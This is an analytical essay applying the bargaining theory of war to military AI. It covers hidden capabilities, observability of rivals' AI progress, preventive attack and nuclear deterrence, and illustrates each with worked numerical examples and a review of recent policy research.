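Wars keep creating hidden information, so it doesn't run out as the objection assumes. In April 1915, nine months into the First World War, Italy secretly promised Britain, France and Russia that it would join them, and it declared war on Austria-Hungary the next month. Romania signed a secret treaty with the same side in August 1916 and attacked ten days later. Each treaty briefly gave one side the kind of hidden ally that Bas and Schub measure before wars. New weapons, new commanders and plans for the next offensive also create hidden information, so an accurate estimate can be badly wrong a year later.

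Governments may also know each other's armies well and still disagree about how much each side can bear. Battles reveal this only slowly, because a state that would give up after three years of losses behaves for those three years like one that would give up after six. In the Iran–Iraq War, which lasted from 1980 to 1988, Iran had retaken most of its lost territory by 1982. By then each army knew the other well, but neither government could know how many more casualties its enemy would accept.

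Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020), in *Rational Quagmires*, show that learning can prolong a war. In their model of a government fighting rebels, the government may grow more hopeful that the rebels are about to collapse the longer they hold out. Suppose the government knows only that the rebels will collapse in one of the next ten years, each equally likely. The chance that they collapse in the coming year is 10 percent at the start, 20 percent after five years and 50 percent after eight. A government that was willing to fight in the first year therefore has more reason to fight in the ninth. Krainin and colleagues use the model to help explain the American experience in Vietnam.

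These replies weaken the claim that hidden information cannot explain a long war, but they also make the theory harder to test. If a war can always generate new secrets, the theory can fit a war of any length by assuming that the secrets ran out or that new ones kept appearing. To test it, a researcher would have to identify new secrets independently of how long the war lasted, then check whether peace became less likely after each one appeared. Secret treaties signed during wars would be a good starting point because they have dates.

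Shirkey explains in *Challenges to the Study of Long Wars* why the records of individual wars rarely settle the question. Many actions fit several explanations, the leaders of one state may have different reasons for continuing to fight, and a single leader may have more than one. For example, Weisiger counts the Iran–Iraq War as a commitment problem because Iraq attacked while Iran was temporarily weak after its revolution. Yet Iran's refusal to settle in 1982 could reflect distrust of Saddam Hussein, a mistaken belief that Iraq would soon collapse, or both.

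### From the length of wars to their causes

Ramsay notes that data on wars that happened are enough to study how wars end, but that using the same data to study why wars begin would create a selection problem. In the example of A and B, the chance of war equals q when q is below the threshold of 0.6. A war takes about two battles to resolve when q is 0.5 and about fourteen when q is 0.1. The largest mistakes therefore produce the longest wars but are the least likely to start one, and a researcher who inferred from the length of these wars that such mistakes were especially likely to cause war would be wrong.

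The wars in the data also over-represent governments that were too optimistic. If ten governments consider similar interventions and misjudge how hard they will be, those that overestimate the difficulty stay out, and the rest go to war and are surprised by how long it takes. A similar problem affects Slantchev's estimate. A weak state usually gives in to a strong one, so the weak states that choose to fight may have hidden strengths or unusual determination. Their wars would last longer than the visible balance of power suggests, so the difference in length between equal and unequal wars would look smaller than if states went to war at random.

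Commitment problems can be important in long wars without being the main cause of war. Suppose hidden information causes 80 out of 100 wars, each lasting four months, and commitment problems cause the other 20, each lasting four years. Hidden information would then cause four times as many wars, but commitment problems would account for three quarters of the months of war and probably most of the deaths. A long war may also have both causes, with a misjudgment starting it and distrust keeping it going.

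To combine the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to compare the lengths of wars that began with and without a secret ally. But the years Bas and Schub studied contain too few wars between optimistic states for a useful comparison.

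## How far do these findings apply to military AI?

Nobody seems to have tested statistically whether hidden AI capability makes states more likely to fight. Military AI is too new, and too few states have much of it, to provide enough data for such a test. Applying the historical findings therefore means arguing by analogy, and the closest analogy is the secret alliance.

Bas and Schub considered secret alliances a useful measure of hidden strength because they were private, and the governments that held them had a reason to hide them and expected to be able to use them. These governments also knew roughly how much strength the alliances added. Military AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

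### What rivals can and cannot see

Satellites can photograph data centers, and trade records show roughly how many advanced chips a country buys. Much of the debate about what such evidence reveals concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a framework that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under this framework, the United States and China would each sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate AI, so each would need to know how far the other's AI had advanced.

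AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can reliably know how far the other's AI has advanced. Chips, computing power and data centers are visible, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of training data, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. The United States could also overestimate China's progress, for example if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that China was surging ahead.

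Military purchases also leave records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such requests show what a military wants, but not whether a supplier delivered it or whether it works.

Battlefield use is more informative. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold up Russian advances. Other governments could study both wars. But software can change a great deal between wars, so this evidence may go out of date faster than a count of tanks.

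The hidden aspects of military AI mostly concern quality, meaning how good the models are, how well an army has built them into its operations, and how often they fail when an enemy interferes. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that AI has no equivalent of the missile counts that Cold War rivals used to assess each other.

Governments knew of their own secret alliances because they signed them, but a company could know of an AI capability before its own government does, since commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work. Until the government found out, it could not take the capability into account when deciding what to demand from a rival. AI Frontiers describes security at the largest Western laboratories as lax, so a foreign intelligence service might even learn of the capability before the company's own government does.

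### Would a state hide its AI?

Revealing a secret capability can impress a rival, but it may also help the rival find a way to counter it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is not unique, so that losing it would matter less, and when the rival would struggle to develop countermeasures.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, dispute a prize worth 100, and would each lose 10 by fighting. B has a secret AI system that makes its forces 1.3 times as strong, which raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to about 0.57. A doesn't suspect this and offers 40, which is what war would be worth to B without the system. With the system, war is worth about 46.5 to B. If A could do nothing about the system, B could reveal it and get 46.5 without fighting. But if A could respond with countermeasures that cut the multiplier to 1.1, war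 would be worth only about 42 to B, and A would offer no more than that. B would then do better to keep the system secret, refuse the 40 and fight.

By this logic, states should be most secretive about the AI that is easiest to counter. A way into an enemy's computer network loses its value once the enemy fixes the flaw, but a large fleet of AI-guided drones is dangerous even to an opponent who has seen it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog also raise the issue of technology spreading in *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long. This matters for AI because a rival may be able to copy a method once it knows the method works.

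The threat of sabotage gives states another reason for secrecy. A state that expects rivals to attack a successful AI program has an incentive to understate its progress, though one that wants to deter an attack has an incentive to exaggerate it. Japan similarly gained from Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army in 1904.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a formal model to study when a state should reveal a new weapon during a crisis. It gives three reasons for doing so. Revealing the technology can replace direct military pressure, restrain a rival inclined to take risks, or offset setbacks in a smaller war that made the state look weak. All three work by changing the rival's estimate of who would win. If states behave this way, hidden AI could produce confrontations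 that end once one side shows what it has.

But the display has to be believable. A missile test shows that the missile flies, but a staged demonstration of an AI system may include only the situations it handles well. Jensen and colleagues preferred a model to the historical record partly because states exaggerate their military power as well as conceal it. Their model shows when revealing a weapon would make sense, but it can't show how often governments do so or how often rivals believe them.

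### Can its owner count on it?

When war triggered an alliance commitment, allies honored it between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. There is no comparable figure for military AI, and even a system's owner may have little idea what it would be.

Fearon's RAND paper gives several reasons for this. Turning a good idea for a weapon into something useful in the field still takes manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions. Some operations, such as a surprise attack on all of a rival's nuclear forces, depend on so many things going right that nobody could estimate the chance of success without a realistic test, which is impossible. Better cyberattacks would add to the doubt, because a commander could never be sure that an enemy had not already broken into the systems an operation relied on.

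If B thinks there is only an even chance that its AI will work, it should put its chance of winning at about 0.53 instead of 0.57. A government that overlooks this doubt will be overconfident, and national security officials are prone to this kind of error. Tests may add to this overconfidence if the AI does well against a simulated enemy that behaves more predictably than a real one.

### Two equal states with hidden AI

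Bas and Schub's method for secret allies can show how hidden AI would change the sum of the two sides' estimates. In the table, A and B each have a CINC score of 0.10, and a working AI system multiplies a state's strength by 1.3. The last column gives B's chance of winning if the CINC scores and the multiplier accurately measure strength.

| Situation | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Sum | B's true chance |
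|---|---|---|---|---|
| B hides a working system | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| B has the system and A expects it | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| B only imagines that its system works | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Both hide working systems | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| A fears a system that B does not have | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Hidden strength and overconfidence give the same sum, 1.07, so researchers cannot use the measure to distinguish them. Historians studying a secret treaty can at least confirm that the ally existed and how large it was, but for AI they would need to know how well the system would have performed in a war that may never have happened.

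The two problems have different remedies. If B's system works, proving this to A brings the sum back to one. If it doesn't, a fair test would correct B's mistake, but B may not want to run one. If A came to share B's mistake, the sum would also fall to one, but B would then get better terms than its real strength justified.

For two countries at a similar technical level, the most realistic case may be that both hide working AI systems. Each knows about its own advantage and overlooks the other's, so both overestimate their chances of winning even though the balance of power has not changed. If each assumed that the other had made similar progress, their estimates would add up to one.

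If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, A would risk a low offer only if it thought the chance that B had a working system was below about 25 percent. If the system doubled B's strength, that threshold would rise to about 45 percent. With a larger possible advantage, A would have to concede more to satisfy a strong B, so it would risk a low offer even when it thought a working system was more likely.

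Hidden AI would also help a weak state less than a hidden ally could, because an ally adds its own forces, while an AI multiplier helps in proportion to what the state already has. Suppose a state with a score of 0.02 faces one with 0.10. A secret ally with a score of 0.03 would raise the sum of the two states' estimates to 1.17, but an AI multiplier of 1.3 would raise it only to 1.04. Cyber weapons could be an exception, since they may not require large conventional forces.

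### More disputes or fewer?

Hidden AI strength resembles a secret ally, which made disputes more common. Shared doubt about whether AI will work is more like uncertainty about a conflict's outcome, which was associated with fewer disputes. A new AI system could easily create both hidden strength and shared doubt.

The historical estimates suggest that the two effects might nearly offset each other. Optimism about secret allies multiplied the odds of a dispute by about 1.6, and a large increase in outcome uncertainty multiplied them by about 0.58. If both applied to the same pair of states and neither affected the other, a 2.7 percent yearly risk of a dispute would fall to about 2.5 percent. But nobody knows how much of either effect AI would produce, so the evidence doesn't clearly show whether AI would raise or lower the risk.

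The calming effect is also the harder one to apply to military AI, because Bas and Schub's measure reflects the distribution of power among states, not doubt about whether a weapon works. In the RAND collection, Fearon nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning about cyberattacks. If each side fears that the other has penetrated its systems, starting an operation becomes riskier for both, which he thinks could make war slightly less likely. He adds that an advantage held by only one side could greatly help that side's conventional operations, at least in the short run.

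Even if both sides start out unsure how well a military AI system will work, its owner may not stay as unsure as its rival. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model, a state can learn its own strength privately, and an army can do this with AI by running its system through thousands of simulated battles without the rival seeing the results. Some doubts will remain, because simulations cannot fully predict how the real enemy will adapt or reveal whether the enemy has already found a flaw. Even so, a system that its owner can test in secret should be more dangerous than one that nobody can test until a war begins.

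### Hidden programs and preventive war

A treaty adds strength as soon as an ally is ready to fight, but an AI program may add little for several years and then a great deal. This delayed jump in power can create a commitment problem. In Quek's laboratory games, power shifts of this kind roughly tripled the rate of war.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large shifts in power mostly result from military investments that states choose to make. A rival that can see such an investment can deter it by threatening to attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival can't see the investment, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

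Suppose again that A and B are equally strong, the prize is 100 and war costs each of them 10. Fighting now is worth 40 to A. If A waits and B is not building anything, they split the prize evenly and A gets 50. If B is secretly building AI that will make it four times as strong as A, B's chance of winning will rise to 0.80 and A will have to settle for about 20. A should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of a secret program is above one in three. If A puts the chance at 40 percent, it will attack, and in six out of ten such cases B will have been building nothing.

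If A could see B's program from the start, B would not begin it, because B would know that going ahead meant war, which is worth 40 to it, while restraint would bring 50. A preventive attack also requires a large multiplier. If the AI would make B less than 1.5 times as strong, A would do better to wait even if it were certain that the program existed. The multiplier of 1.3 in the earlier table could cause a war through a misjudged offer, but it would give A no reason for a preventive attack.

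Two recent analyses disagree about whether poor intelligence on a rival's AI progress makes a first strike more likely. According to AI Frontiers, it would push states toward striking first because missing a rival's breakthrough could be disastrous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence on AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. It adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

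Either could be right, depending on what a government believes before it receives any intelligence. In the example, if A initially sees a 20 percent chance that B has a program and learns nothing more, it will wait. With perfect intelligence, it would attack in the one case in five where it found a program. If A starts at 50 percent and learns nothing more, it will always attack, so perfect intelligence would halve the number of wars. Good intelligence also discourages B from starting a program, so its full benefit is larger than these figures suggest.

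A state's intentions can be hidden as well as its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a signaling model of Fearon's to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. The state tries to show that it would not abuse its new power, rather than that it is willing to fight, as in Fearon's original. Its rival has to decide whether to attack before the advantage arrives. If the rival would keep something worth 50 under a restrained state and nothing under an unrestrained one, and fighting now is worth 40, it should attack if it thinks the chance that the state is unrestrained is above 20 percent. A simple promise doesn't help, because an unrestrained state would make the same one.

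### What has changed since 1923

The sample of secret alliances ends more than twenty years before the first nuclear weapons. In his RAND paper, Fearon argues that these weapons changed what military strength can achieve, and that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is unlikely to reverse that change. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is less than half the size of South Korea's and 7 percent of the size of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

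Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can throw the other. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How badly each side wants the prize then matters at least as much as its strength. In such crises, a hidden AI multiplier would matter less than hidden strength did in the nineteenth century, and hidden resolve would matter more.

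The risk of nuclear destruction also lets the two sides be more optimistic about winning without ruling out a settlement. Suppose a war over the prize of 100 carries a 5 percent chance of nuclear destruction, which would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side. This adds 50 to the ordinary war losses of 10, so each side expects to lose 60. If both governments felt certain of winning, each would value the war at only 40, and they could still divide the prize. With only the ordinary losses, the same confidence would leave no possible settlement. The remaining danger is that each side expects the other to give way first, or that a leader thinks the nuclear risk is negligible.

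This logic might not hold if AI allowed a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every warhead. Fearon thinks neither is likely, because the rival could hide its weapons, add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or deliver bombs by means other than missiles. He still expects the effort to keep nuclear forces safe to cause arms races and new dangers. Nuclear weapons also offer no protection in many disputes, because one side has none or the territory is too marginal to risk a nuclear war over. The historical findings should apply better to these disputes than to a threat against a nuclear power's survival.

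Leaders' beliefs about the technology may matter more than what it can do. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a rival's progress could lead to an attack even if the feared capability was impossible. This resembles the bottom row of the table, where A overrates B. In the simple model, that mistake keeps the peace because it makes A offer more. But when A fears a future advantage instead of a present one, the same mistake gives it a reason to attack.

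Satellites, which Early and Gartzke's study associated with fewer major attacks, show troop movements and data centers but reveal little about the quality of software. AI can help governments interpret the images. CSIS argues in *Algorithmic Stability* that a state able to process more information is more likely to notice windows of opportunity as well as risks, so better information need not make it more cautious. AI can also help armies hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and RAND colleagues, 2026) recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI to exploit deception. If other armies do the same, even counting an enemy's forces could become harder.

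The secret-alliance estimate is an average over many pairs of states, while most writing on AI and war is about the United States and China. If the two countries had a 20 percent yearly chance of a dispute, multiplying the odds by 1.6 would raise it to about 29 percent. However, we can't tell from an average whether they would respond to hidden strength as the other pairs did.

### How analysts apply the theory to AI

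Researchers who start from the same bargaining theory disagree about the risk of war over advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, applies Fearon's 1995 article and argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Fearon's own view of AGI suggests a lower risk, because he doubts that it would let one nuclear power dominate another.

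The disagreement is largely about how much AI would shift the balance of power. If AI could make a state safe from nuclear retaliation, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack first, as in the example where B becomes four times as strong. Without that protection, even a very large conventional advantage might not justify a war with a nuclear power.

RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, lists six possible causes: shifts in the balance of power, preventive wars, lower costs of aggression, social upheaval, accidents, and bad advice from AI tools. The researchers think none of these is likely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further safeguards. The list does not include hidden strength as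 a separate item. The closest item is bad advice, which can make a government overconfident even when its rival is hiding nothing.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) look more closely at preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

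Differences in information could help explain this result. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and has to judge only whether its rival is about to catch up. A state without it must judge both whether the rival is close and whether AGI will deliver as much power as people expect. If it gives each an even chance, it sees only a 25 percent chance of a large shift, below the threshold of one in three in the earlier example. The state with AGI, facing the same even chance that its rival will catch up, would be above the threshold. (If it is four times as strong, fighting now is worth 70 to it. Waiting brings 80 if the rival fails and 50 if the rival draws level, so its threshold is also one in three.)

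*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, destroying a rival's AI program might not be feasible, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. The first reason would weaken as AI became more capable, but the other two might not.

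Conflict short of war may be more likely. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. The basic result does not depend on hidden information, so frequent AI sabotage would not by itself be evidence that states were misjudging each other's strength.

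Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the RAND collection about whether faster development would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She wants that period to be short and progress to be visible, for example through published tests and records of computing power. She also thinks AGI could later help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

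The bargaining theory supports the transparency in Kreps's proposal more than its speed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, visible programs are safer because a rival can deter them by threatening to attack. This works only if the threat is credible, which is doubtful between nuclear powers. Moving faster would shorten the time in which states could misjudge each other, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden.

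Transparency about what AI can do may carry its own risk. Discussing Burdette and Demelash's work in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) points out that AI makes war more likely if leaders believe it is powerful, which leaves policy experts unsure how much to tell them. Governments have no reason to fight over AI if they think it will change little, but they may want to act before a rival does once they understand how much it could change.
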